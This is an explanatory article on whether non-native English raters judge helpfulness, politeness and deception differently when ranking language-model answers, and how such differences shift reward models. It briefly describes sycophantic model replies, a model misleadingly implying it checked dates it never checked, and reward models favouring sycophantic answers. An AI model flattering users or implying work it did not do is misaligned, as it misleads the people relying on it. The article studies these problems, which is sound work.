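# Do non-native English raters judge helpfulness, tone and deception differently?

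## Who rates language models, and what "non-native" means

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words come next. To turn one into a usable assistant, developers pay people to compare two or more of its answers to the same request and pick the best, then train the model on those choices. These people are called raters, or in some studies annotators or labellers. Many are non-native speakers of English, meaning they learned it as a second language after early childhood. If they read flattery, politeness or evasion differently from native speakers, or care about them to different degrees, the make-up of a rating team could affect how an assistant talks to everyone who uses it.

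### From a rating to a model's behaviour

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant training technique and divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Second, the developer combines the rankings if more than one person has ranked the same answers. Third, the developer uses these rankings, known as preference data, to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well raters would like any given answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so raters' choices affect those models too.

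*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairwise comparisons (36 for a ranking of nine answers) and used a standard formula to turn them into scores. To save money, it had a single contractor label most comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would often have disagreed with the first.

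An example from that project shows how raters' taste in wording can end up in a model. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Labellers may then have favoured cautious phrasing, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They did not test this. If they were right, the problem came from the instructions rather than anyone's first language, but a misreading of cautious phrasing that many raters shared could affect a model in the same way.

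### Who does the rating

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. By nationality, 22% (four people) were Filipino, another 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The survey results don't include first languages. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on which text to flag as sensitive and how to rank answers, write good replies to delicate prompts, and say which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise. The screening didn't test English directly, but someone with weak English would have struggled to reach the rough cut-off of 75% agreement.

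Other early projects recruited differently. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them by country. The main contributors to an early Anthropic dataset all lived in the United States, and all the raters for a DeepMind project lived in the United Kingdom. The comparison lists OpenAI's figures as countries of residence, although OpenAI had asked about nationality. This small error is typical of the subject, where nationality, residence and first language are easily confused.

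For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gave candidates a 50-minute English test covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two to pass. A second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing, with a pass mark of 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In a third, candidates had to agree with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. The last test asked for at least six written answers. A fluent second-language speaker could pass all four tests. The second and third selected people who already shared the team's view of a good answer, so a native speaker with other priorities could fail them.

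Those practices date from 2022 and 2023. For 2025, Deel's *2025 IN REVIEW*, based on the payroll company's own data, puts 58.2% of "AI trainers" in the United States, followed by India (7.2%), the Philippines (4.6%), Canada (2.1%), Kenya (1.7%) and Nigeria. ITPro's news article on the same data, *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, puts the total at more than 70,000 workers at over 600 organisations, with tasks ranging from basic annotation to expert feedback in medicine or economics. Not all of these workers compare answers, and one firm's data may not match the whole market. Country shares can also shift quickly, as when an annotation platform closed in Nigeria. Above all, a worker's country does not establish their first language. Many people in the United States learned English as adults, and many in Kenya have used it since childhood.

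A handful of job advertisements can show what some employers ask for, but cannot describe the market. One undated listing from Localization Academy is titled *English (U.S. Native) AI Trainer & Evaluator (Remote, Hourly Contractor)*. Toloka only asked applicants to state their level of English in *AI Trainer* (2026), an April advertisement for work that includes rating. For other languages, employers tend to want native or near-native command of the language under review and accept a lower level of English. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, wanted people who would compare Chinese answers to have native or near-native Chinese and "excellent command over English", and to take a written test. RWS TrainAI, a data supplier, wanted native-level Hebrew but accepted English from B2 (upper intermediate) to C2 (mastery) on the European scale. For *MENLO* (2025), a research project on answers in 47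 languages, the outside vendor's annotators had to pass a fluency certification wherever they lived, and the project's own experts had a 30-minute language interview.

AI systems now also do part of the rating. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the language model Qwen 3 235B produced the preference labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used model judges to train other models on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right, the kind of task where tone and honesty matter most. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the overall share of rating that AI does. People can still influence a model judge's ratings, because the judge may have been trained on their preferences. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), each training example paired a preference label with a person's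 explanation of the choice in a sentence or two. If that person mistook an evasive answer for a modest one, the judge would learn both the mistake and the reason for it.

### Four things that "non-native" runs together

Taken literally, "non-native" refers to order of acquisition, meaning which language a person learned first and when they started learning English. This alone predicts less than one might expect. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had 21 annotators judge whether one statement follows from another statement or a picture. They were mostly Italians, Germans and others whose first language was not English. On average, the annotators had started learning English before the age of eight and rated their own reading at 5.7 out of 6.

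Proficiency is how well a person can use English now, whether measured by a test or self-reported. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Two groups of native-speaking crowdworkers got 68.5% and 69.0% right, while a group of second-language students got 80.8%. The students knew more linguistics and very likely paid closer attention, so the result doesn't show that second-language speakers are better with pronouns. But hiring on native status alone would have selected the less accurate annotators.

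Surveys often use one scale for both when people learned English and how well they know it. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate chatbot answers and describe their English: 59.1% chose "native speaker", 27.0% "fluent", 10.7% "advanced", and about 3% "intermediate" or "basic". The first option is about when someone learned the language, and the rest are about how well they know it. Neither a native speaker who reads poorly nor a professional editor who grew up speaking Dutch can accurately report their proficiency on this scale.

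English also has many established varieties, each with its own norms. A rater in Lagos or Delhi may have used Nigerian or Indian English since childhood, at school and at home. In both varieties, "Kindly send the form by Friday" is ordinary courtesy, but to many Americans it sounds stiff, even impatient. A Nigerian rater who marks that sentence as polite is reading it correctly by Nigerian norms. Calling this rater "non-native" is often false, but "native" hides the fact that the rater's norms are not American.

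In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of which variety of English people learned from the effect of whether they learned English first. They asked 124 people for their native language, their level of English and how often they used it, and asked the native English speakers how they had learned it. They used "Western native" for native speakers who had learned from native speakers from countries such as Britain, the United States, Australia or Canada. Participants wrote prompts for language models, including food reviews meant to convey a particular rating. When OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed a rating wrongly, it guessed too high about half the time for non-native writers, around 60% of the time for native writers and 70% for Western natives. Poor English is an unlikely explanation, since most participants put their English at the top two levels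 of the European scale. Different habits of praise and complaint seem likelier, and Reusens and colleagues also suggest cultural differences. However, the participants were writing reviews, and how someone writes a complaint may not carry over to how they judge a chatbot's reply.

Culture covers what people expect of a helper, a stranger or an expert, whatever language they are speaking. Two raters with the same variety of English and the same test score may agree that an answer is blunt but disagree about whether bluntness is a fault. They differ in criterion weighting, which is how much each quality counts towards the overall verdict. In a reading difference, two raters take the same words to mean different things. Low proficiency mainly risks causing reading differences, while variety can cause either kind. Culture probably affects weighting more than reading, though it also affects what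 people think is implied.

### What raters have to notice

Developers partly define "better" through their instructions to raters. OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user while it was collecting InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even with such rules, much still depends on raters noticing what an answer doesn't spell out, for example when a user sends a model a draft novel and asks whether it is ready for literary agents.

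A model asked about a book might reply, "The chapter titles are very well chosen." This implies that the rest of the book is not so good. A meaning that the speaker conveys without stating, and that the hearer must infer, is called an implicature. A rater who misses it will take the reply as a compliment.

Suppose the user then asks about historical accuracy and the model, which has checked nothing, answers, "I found no errors in your dates." The sentence is literally true, but it falsely implies that the model checked, which is a misleading implicature. To catch it, a rater has to draw the inference and have some reason to doubt it, so perfect English would not be enough.

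"Agents might find the opening a little slow" contains two hedges, "might" and "a little", which lower the speaker's commitment. One reader takes the sentence as a minor reservation and another as a polite way of saying that the opening fails. Hedges can also mislead. OpenAI told its labellers that a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should not answer "It's not totally clear", because she never went.

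Sarcasm means saying roughly the opposite of what you mean, as in "Oh good, another novel that opens with a dream." Assistants are seldom sarcastic unprompted, but some users ask them to be. The sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues published include one for a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically, and a rater who missed the sarcasm would mark a good answer to that prompt as rude.

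Last, the user insists that agents do not mind spelling mistakes, and the model replies, "You're right, and with a voice like yours they won't even notice." This is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists tests of whether a model repeats the user's opinion, how fast it gives way under pressure, and whether it excessively validates users' preferred image of themselves. People do not always agree on what counts as sycophancy, even with a written rubric. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators, two of whom were also co-authors, labelled 48 exchanges, and pairs of annotators gave the same final verdict 86.1% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. They agreed least (alpha 0.46) on whether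 the user had given the model a cue to go along with.

Ordinary raters sometimes reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to people who held a mistaken belief. One answer was sycophantic and the other was truthful and helpful, and five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the model that predicted preferences for Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The misconceptions were hard because of the facts involved, and even raters with flawless English can believe a false answer that sounds confident.

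As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied raters' proficiency in English and measured how they judge sycophancy or deception in a model's answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it varied the language of the prompts, across 38 languages, and used people fluent in both English and the target language to check the translations.

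## How a difference between raters passes into preference data

Even without that experiment, we can work out how a difference between two groups of raters would affect a reward model. If native and non-native speakers compared answers to the novelist who asks whether a draft is ready for agents, one group might mark every answer lower than the other does (a difference in severity). It might also be less consistent, picking one answer today and the other tomorrow (rater noise). The two groups might also differ in criterion weighting or in how they read the text.

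In each case the developer sees only that raters disagree. Differences in severity usually disappear when raters compare answers instead of scoring them, and noise weakens what the reward model learns. Differences in how raters weigh criteria or read the answers are more serious, because they can make the reward model favour the opposite answer.

### Scores and comparisons

Language testers have long had to deal with harsh and lenient markers. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a text one score rather than the score just below it:

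log-odds of the higher score = quality of the text − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − scale step

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means an even chance, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 (a probability of 0.73), and 2 means about 7.4 to 1 (0.88). The difficulty term allows for criteria on which high marks are rare. The scale step allows for the possibility that getting from 6 to 7 may be harder than getting from 3 to 4. If a text has quality 2, and the criterion and the step each subtract 0.5, a rater of severity 0 choosing between two adjacent scores gives the higher one with probability 0.73, while a rater of severity 1 gives it with probability 0.5.

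*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also applies the model to AI raters, using the same formula for people and language models that score summaries. This form of the model distinguishes raters only by severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even many extended versions treat all raters as equally consistent, so they cannot represent a rater who is noisier than the rest.

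Reward models usually rest on a different formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, and the log-odds of choosing A are rA − rB. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on differences in reward. Since only the differences matter, adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes none of the predictions. The model is a simplification because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, and no set of rewards can reproduce that.

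### Severity cancels and noise shrinks the gap

Suppose a harsh rater takes a fixed amount s off every answer. The rater then values A at rA − s and B at rB − s, so the gap is (rA − s) − (rB − s) = rA − rB, and the severity cancels. The difficulty and scale-step terms of the Rasch model cancel in the same way, as long as the rater judges both answers by the same criterion.

A rater's overall strictness cancels out when they compare two items, as Andrich showed in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978). He started from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's observation that someone in a generous mood will think a little better of both handwriting samples they are comparing. British exam researchers have relied on the same property to compare standards between exam boards. In *Paired Comparison Methods* (2007), Bramley explains that the judges only need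 to decide which of two scripts is better, so it doesn't matter how good they think the scripts are in absolute terms. If non-native raters were stricter than native raters but otherwise identical, a reward model trained on their comparisons would therefore be the same as one trained on native raters' comparisons.

A rater's severity cancels out only if the same person judges both answers. When a developer builds pairs from separate scores, a strict rater may have scored one answer and a lenient rater the other. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) gives an example from a German test whose trained markers differed widely in severity. One candidate averaged 4.50 and another 4.33, but after Eckes adjusted for the markers' severity, the scores became 4.03 and 4.65. Rankings of AI systems can shift in the same way. In *Correcting Human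 Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) adjusted for the habits of 15 raters who had scored summaries for OpenAI, and two systems trained on human feedback overtook the one with the highest raw average. However, they fitted a separate model for each system, which makes comparisons between systems uncertain, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

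The rater must also be equally strict with both answers. Someone who is strict only with blunt answers takes marks off A but not off B, which in effect gives politeness more weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model with a term for this kind of bias towards a class of items. The term cancels when both items belong to the class, but not when only one does.

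A noisy rater sees the same gap as everyone else but follows it less reliably. Shejole and colleagues multiply the gap by a number, β, that stands for the rater's sensitivity:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(rA − rB))

At β = 1 the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, at 0 the rater chooses at random, and below 0 the rater tends to pick the worse answer. Halving β has the same effect as halving the gap. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a rater who picked the better answer 90% of the time would then pick it only 75% of the time.

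Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a true gap of 1, and the second group of raters is half as sensitive to that gap as the first. (These numbers are invented for illustration, like those in the examples below.) The first group picks A with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.62. If each group supplies half the comparisons, A wins about 68% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.74, which is a quarter too small but still favours A. Training on this reward still moves the language model in the right direction, but less strongly, because developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, and a smaller gap offsets less of that penalty.

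This holds if the noise is the same for every answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, under mild conditions, such noise leaves the learned order of the answers unchanged. But raters with weaker English may well be noisier on some answers, such as those full of idioms. Suppose an idiomatic answer is 2 points better than a dull one, and a plainly worded answer is 1.5 points better than the same dull one. If raters are half as sensitive to differences in quality when one of the answers is the idiomatic one, the reward model learns gaps of 1 and 1.5. Unless raters also compare the idiomatic and plainly worded answers directly, the model will rank the plainly worded one first, although the idiomatic one is better.

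### Weighting and reading differences can reverse the result

In another example, answer A tells the novelist frankly that the middle chapters drag, while answer B is charming and avoids the subject. Both groups of raters give A 2 for honesty and 0 for politeness, and B 0 for honesty and 2 for politeness. Group 1 gives honesty a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 0.5, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. Group 2 reverses these weights, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. The gap is 1 for Group 1, which prefers A with probability 0.73, and −1 for Group 2, which prefers A with probability 0.27.

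Standard training does not use the raters' identities, so for a single pair the reward model fits the average of the raters' probabilities. If 80% of the judgements come from Group 2, the share for A is 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.36, which corresponds to log-odds of about −0.57.

| Who rates (illustrative) | Share preferring A | Learned gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 0.73 | 1.00 |
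| Half Group 1, half Group 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20% Group 1, 80% Group 2 | 0.36 | −0.57 |
| Group 2 only | 0.27 | −1.00 |

With an even mix of raters from the two groups, the reward model scores the two answers as equally good, though no rater thinks they are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person whose tastes such a model represents a "mythical user". If the developer hires more people from Group 2, the model starts to score charm above honesty without any rater changing their mind.

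Weighting a criterion differs from being strict about it. Weighting is how much a difference in politeness, for example, counts when one answer is more polite than the other. A rater who is strict about politeness might take a point off every answer, but this cancels when two answers are compared, like any other severity. In Eckes's study, markers showed this kind of strictness or leniency in about 38% of the combinations of marker and criterion, where they were noticeably harsher or milder than their general severity would predict.

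Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when raters use different criteria. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had to pick the more helpful and honest answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then had each model score pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into doing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The raters differed because of their instructions, not their first language, but the models were trained without any information about why they differed. The same would therefore apply to a mixed team of native and non-native speakers if they weighted the criteria differently.

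Raters who read an answer differently can produce exactly the same data as raters who weight qualities differently. Suppose everyone uses Group 1's weights, answer A is still the frank one, and answer B is now "The chapter titles are very well chosen." Raters who hear the implied criticism give B 2 for honesty and 2 for politeness, which makes it worth 3, against 2 for A. Raters who take B as plain praise give it 0 for honesty, which makes it worth 1. Those who hear the criticism prefer A with probability 0.27, and those who don't prefer it with probability 0.73, the same figures as before. If the problem is weighting, the developer could tell raters which quality matters more. That would not help raters who missed the criticism, because they already put honesty first and think B is dishonest.

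Raters can also interpret their instructions differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they may then be labelling for different goals without anyone recording it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "useful" and another takes it to mean "obliging", they will give different weight to the same qualities in a response.

Pooling also loses most of the information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, a model tells the novelist "I found no errors in your dates" without having checked any. If 20% of raters notice the trick and prefer a candid answer by a gap of 5, while the other 80% prefer the misleading one by 0.75, the average gap is 0.4 in favour of the candid answer. But the first group can only pick the candid answer nearly every time, however strongly they prefer it. It therefore wins only 46% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.18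 in favour of the misleading one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the data leaves out something that affects raters' choices, no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

### Why more raters may not help

A rater's estimate of the gap between responses A and B is the sum of the true gap, any deviation that the rater's whole group shares, and an individual error. If the individual errors are independent, some favor A and others favor B, so they partly cancel when averaged, and the typical size of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters. Averaging within the group doesn't reduce the shared deviation, because it pushes every rater the same way.

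Taking a majority vote among more raters reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a difference in how most raters weigh honesty and politeness. In the noise example, a single half-sensitive rater picks the better answer 62% of the time, a majority of 25 picks it about 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99%. In the weighting example, where 80% of raters come from Group 2, a single randomly chosen rater picks the honest answer 36% of the time, a majority of 25 only about 7%, and a majority of 101 about 0.2%. The larger team is therefore nearly certain to produce Group 2's choice. If Group 2 had made that choice because they misread the answer, rather than because they valued politeness more, the majority would be wrong just as often.

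Developers often judge the quality of their data by how often raters agree, but very different teams can have the same rate of agreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. A team whose members all have the same opinion but pick the wrong answer by accident 16% of the time would produce that figure, because two raters agree when both are right or both make a mistake (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A team that never makes mistakes would also produce it if 84% of its members always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other. Correcting for chance agreement would not distinguish the two teams, because both choose the answers in the same proportions.

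Agreement on scores can mislead in other ways. If one rater gives three answers 6, 5 and 4, and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, their scores never match, but they rank the answers identically and would produce the same comparisons. High agreement doesn't prove that the data is good either, because raters who all miss the same implicature will agree with one another. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a related problem when nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. On the question about violence, the models agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the fitted thresholds for the response options did not follow the expected order, in which "strongly agree" requires a more violent comment than "agree".

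Some of the four differences are easier to identify if the developer records who made each judgement and has several people judge the same answers. The developer can then compare raters' scores on the same answers to see who is more severe. Asking people the same question again, after they have forgotten their first answer, helps the developer measure noise. In the first of the two 73% teams, raters would give the same answer only 73% of the time, and in the second they always would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that the developer needs rankings of at least three answers to recover hidden types of rater from anonymous data.

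None of this shows whether raters weigh honesty and politeness differently or understand the answer differently, because a rater can misunderstand answers consistently. Separate scores for honesty and politeness would help, since raters who differ only in how they weigh the two should give the same scores and still choose different answers. If their honesty scores differ, they may have understood the answer differently or may have different standards of honesty. To find out which, someone has to ask them what they think the answer means.

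## Experiments on implied meaning, sarcasm and emotional tone

Linguists have studied how second-language speakers interpret English sentences since the early 1980s. Typically, they present a short dialogue between two people and ask what the second speaker meant. The dialogues don't involve language models, but they contain much of what a rater has to notice, such as faint praise, evasive replies and jokes in which the speaker means the opposite of what they say. Second-language speakers usually miss more of these meanings than native speakers do. The gap shrinks as their English improves, and on some tasks it almost disappears.

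### How a reader works out an implicature

The standard account of implied meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. *Implicature Comprehension in L2* (Mitchelson, 2011) explains the account and tests it on students. Grice assumed that people in a conversation are cooperating and expect each other to follow four maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). When a speaker openly breaks a maxim, the hearer still assumes the speaker is cooperating and looks for an unstated message that would make sense of the remark.

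One of Grice's examples is a reference letter that says little more than that the candidate attended tutorials regularly. The writer knows that the hiring committee wants to hear much more, so the committee infers that the writer has nothing good to add. The same reasoning works for the reply to the novelist, "The chapter titles are very well chosen":

1. The novelist asked about the book, but the reply only covers the chapter titles.
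2. Someone who had read the book and wanted to help could say a lot more.
3. The reply makes sense if the speaker thinks poorly of the rest and would rather not say so.
4. The speaker can expect the novelist to work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.

A second-language reader can go wrong at any of the three steps in working out an implied meaning. The first step requires vocabulary and grammar. *Second language learners' comprehension of conversational implicatures in English*, a study of 110 Indonesian students, lists both among the influences on comprehension, along with exposure to English. The second step requires a shared idea of how much a helpful person says. *Factors Influencing the Comprehension of Conversational Implicatures by Native and Non-Native Speakers* (Kavetska, 2021) retells an example from Keenan's 1976 work on Madagascar. Asked where their mother is, a Malagasy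 speaker may answer that she is either at home or at the market. A Western listener infers that the speaker doesn't know which, but a Malagasy listener doesn't draw that inference, because people there often keep such details to themselves. The third step requires knowing what a reference letter or a reader's report normally contains.

Readers may also miss an implied meaning because they lack confidence in their English. Kavetska cites a suggestion by Zufferey and colleagues that people with weaker English may notice that a remark doesn't fit, blame their own English and stop looking for an explanation. A 2002 study by the linguist Naoko Taguchi, summarised by Mitchelson, is consistent with this, though it had only eight participants. The more proficient Japanese learners understood more implied meanings than the less proficient ones, but the difference disappeared when Taguchi also counted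 their guesses. A rater who half suspects that a compliment is really a criticism may likewise dismiss the suspicion.

Readers who know a set phrase can skip most of the reasoning. "Is the Pope Catholic?", for example, means "obviously, yes". In Kavetska's test, every native speaker and every German understood it, but only 71% of Chinese speakers and 65% of speakers of South Asian languages did. Kavetska attributes this to religious background. However, Mitchelson used "Does the sun rise in the east?", which requires no knowledge of Catholicism. Only 13 of 19 non-native speakers chose the right meaning, compared with 17 of 19 native speakers.

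### How large the gap is

Lawrence Bouton ran the first large test at the University of Illinois in 1986 and published it in 1988. He gave 33 short written dialogues to 436 newly arrived international students and 28 Americans, and asked them to choose between several interpretations, with no time limit. The students averaged 554 on the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Kavetska equates that score roughly with upper intermediate (B2). Bouton took the right answers from what most Americans in a pilot study had written, and the wrong ones from common non-native answers.

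According to Kavetska, the students averaged 20.75 out of 33 (63%) and the Americans 28.25 (86%). Mitchelson reports 79% for the students, a figure Bouton calculated after excluding five unreliable items. By either figure, people with enough English to enter an American university missed, on average, at least a fifth of the implicatures.

In one dialogue, Bill hears that his old friend Peter has been out dancing with Bill's wife while Bill was away on business. Bill says, "Peter knows how to be a really good friend, doesn't he?" Most of the Americans (86%) took this to mean that Peter was not behaving like a good friend. Only 39% of the students did, while half thought Bill was saying that he trusted Peter.

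Taguchi's *Comprehending implied meaning in english as a foreign language* (2005) tested 46 native speakers at an American university and 160 Japanese students at a college in Japan on spoken dialogues. Of the 38 items, 16 were indirect refusals, such as answering "Let's go to the movies" with "I have to finish my paper by eight in the morning." Another 16 were mostly indirect opinions, such as answering a question about whether you like the people upstairs with "We're always visiting each other." The other six were fillers. Mitchelson reports that the native speakers averaged 37.4 correct answers and took 9.5 seconds over each, while the Japanese students averaged 25.5 and took 20 seconds. The students found the refusals easier, probably because refusals follow a familiar pattern.

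The students' mistakes suggest that part of this gap comes from listening. They tended to choose options that repeated words from the end of the dialogue, as if that was all they could remember. Raters who compare written answers can reread them, so they should make fewer such mistakes. Speed could still matter for raters who are paid by the task or have a time limit, because someone who needs twice as long to work out a reply may settle for its literal meaning.

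Mitchelson's own experiment was much smaller, with 19 native and 19 non-native speakers at the University of Georgia. Participants read four dialogues with an implicature and one without. Everyone understood the literal one. On the other four, native speakers chose the intended meaning 70 times out of 76, and non-native speakers 49 times.

Mitchelson also asked participants to explain each dialogue in their own words before they saw any options. For each of the four dialogues, at most three of the 19 non-native speakers and only two to five of the native speakers gave the full implied meaning. Mitchelson only accepted explanations that mentioned the implied emotion or emphasis, so many who failed may have understood the main point but written a short answer. Still, multiple-choice tests probably overestimate how much people would notice by themselves, because the options are a clue that there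 may be a hidden meaning, and raters usually get no such clue. However, O'Connell (2019) tested 255 learners with both kinds of question in *Comprehension of Converstational Implicature* and concluded that multiple choice was a defensible way to test implicature.

### Culture or proficiency

Bouton attributed the gap to cultural differences. Although the students' English was at a similar level, the Europeans did significantly better than the Koreans, Japanese and mainland Chinese. On the item about Peter, 70% of Spanish and Portuguese speakers agreed with the Americans, compared with 43% of Germans and 33% of mainland Chinese. When Bouton retested 30 of the students four and a half years later, they did about as well as the Americans on 20 of the 33 items, up from five. The items they still misunderstood depended on American attitudes to subjects such as marriage and friendship. Their scores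 did not correlate significantly with their results on general English tests.

The missing correlation is weak evidence, because a sample of 30 people with similar English can't reveal much about the effect of proficiency. Taguchi's study is a better test because the learners' English varied more, while their culture varied little, as all of them were Japanese. The more proficient students understood significantly more, but they weren't faster. O'Connell found that implicature makes listening questions harder but that understanding it isn't a separate skill, so someone's score on ordinary listening questions is a good guide to how well they will understand implied meanings. Mitchelson set all the dialogues between students on campus so that they wouldn't require special cultural knowledge, and the non-native speakers still did worse.

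Kavetska repeated part of Bouton's test online with 22 native and 139 non-native English speakers, using 12 of the original items and five new ones. Non-native speakers who rated their own English at B2 got 73% right, those at C1 (advanced) 78% and those at C2 80%, while native speakers got 85%. First language made a bigger difference than self-rated level. German speakers got 86% right, slightly more than the native English speakers, and speakers of South Asian languages got 59%.

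| First language | Understated criticism | Irony | "Is the Pope Catholic?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 69% | 87% | 100% |
| Slavic languages | 64% | 80% | 90% |
| Romance languages | 62% | 79% | 96% |
| Chinese | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| South Asian languages | 43% | 52% | 65% |
| English | 65% | 76% | 100% |

These percentages are the shares of expected answers in Kavetska's test. Some groups were tiny (only seven Chinese speakers), and Kavetska did not match them for proficiency. The numbers of people at each level also add up to 157 rather than 139. A 27-point gap between two groups of about 20 people is still hard to explain by chance alone, but the exact figures are not reliable.

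Kavetska argues that the South Asian group's difficulties did not come from poor English, since English is an official language in their countries and like a second native language to them. Drawing partly on personal experience, Kavetska suggests that these communities value directness. The scoring may also have contributed. Bouton defined the right answer as the one most Americans gave, so a reader who follows the norms of Indian English may understand implicature and still lose a mark whenever those norms differ from American ones.

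Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with English. Kavetska translated the test into German and gave it to 26 other native German speakers, who got 78% right, less than the Germans who took it in English. This suggests that a reader can miss the expected answer in any language. It doesn't mean that Germans understand implicature better in English, because the two samples had different backgrounds.

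Overall, the evidence doesn't support Bouton's view for people whose English is still developing, because proficiency clearly matters among them. The view is more plausible for people who already read English well, though even they may not quite match native speakers. Indiana University's *Implicature*, a teaching page, describes a 2013 study in which Carsten Roever gave a 10-item test to highly proficient learners and native speakers, and the native speakers scored significantly higher. A developer that requires fluent reading, as Meta did for Llama 2, will have excluded most people with the largest comprehension problems. The remaining problems will depend more on whether raters know the kind of situation an answer describes.

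### Faint praise is hard for everyone

The reply about chapter titles is what researchers call understated negative evaluation, in which someone avoids criticising a thing by praising an unimportant part of it. This type was the hardest in Kavetska's test, for native speakers too. In the most difficult item, one teacher asks another what he thought of a student's term paper, and he answers, "I thought it was well typed." Only 46% of native speakers gave the expected answer, that he didn't like it, while 29% thought he considered it a good paper and liked its form but not its content, and 17% thought he simply liked it. Of the Chinese speakers, 57% gave the expected answer, as did 38% of the Germans and 15% of the speakers of South Asian languages.

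Other studies also found that learners struggle with understated criticism. Rızaoğlu and Yavuz (2017), in *English Language Learners' Comprehension and Production of Implicatures*, tested 90 upper-intermediate Turkish students, who did fairly well overall but had considerable difficulty with this type. When Bouton retested a different set of students after 17 months in the United States, they had improved on several types of implicature but not on indirect criticism or irony. In Kavetska's study, non-native speakers who had lived in an English-speaking country got 68% of the understated criticism items right, compared with 49% for those who hadn't.

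Knowledge of the setting seems to matter at least as much. Two of these items came from university life, and people who had studied philosophy answered them correctly 65% and 94% of the time, compared with 31% and 67% for everyone else. They did no better on the other items. Some of them may have recognised Grice's reference letter, which is a standard example in philosophy courses, but experience of writing references could also have helped, since it teaches people what a good one looks like.

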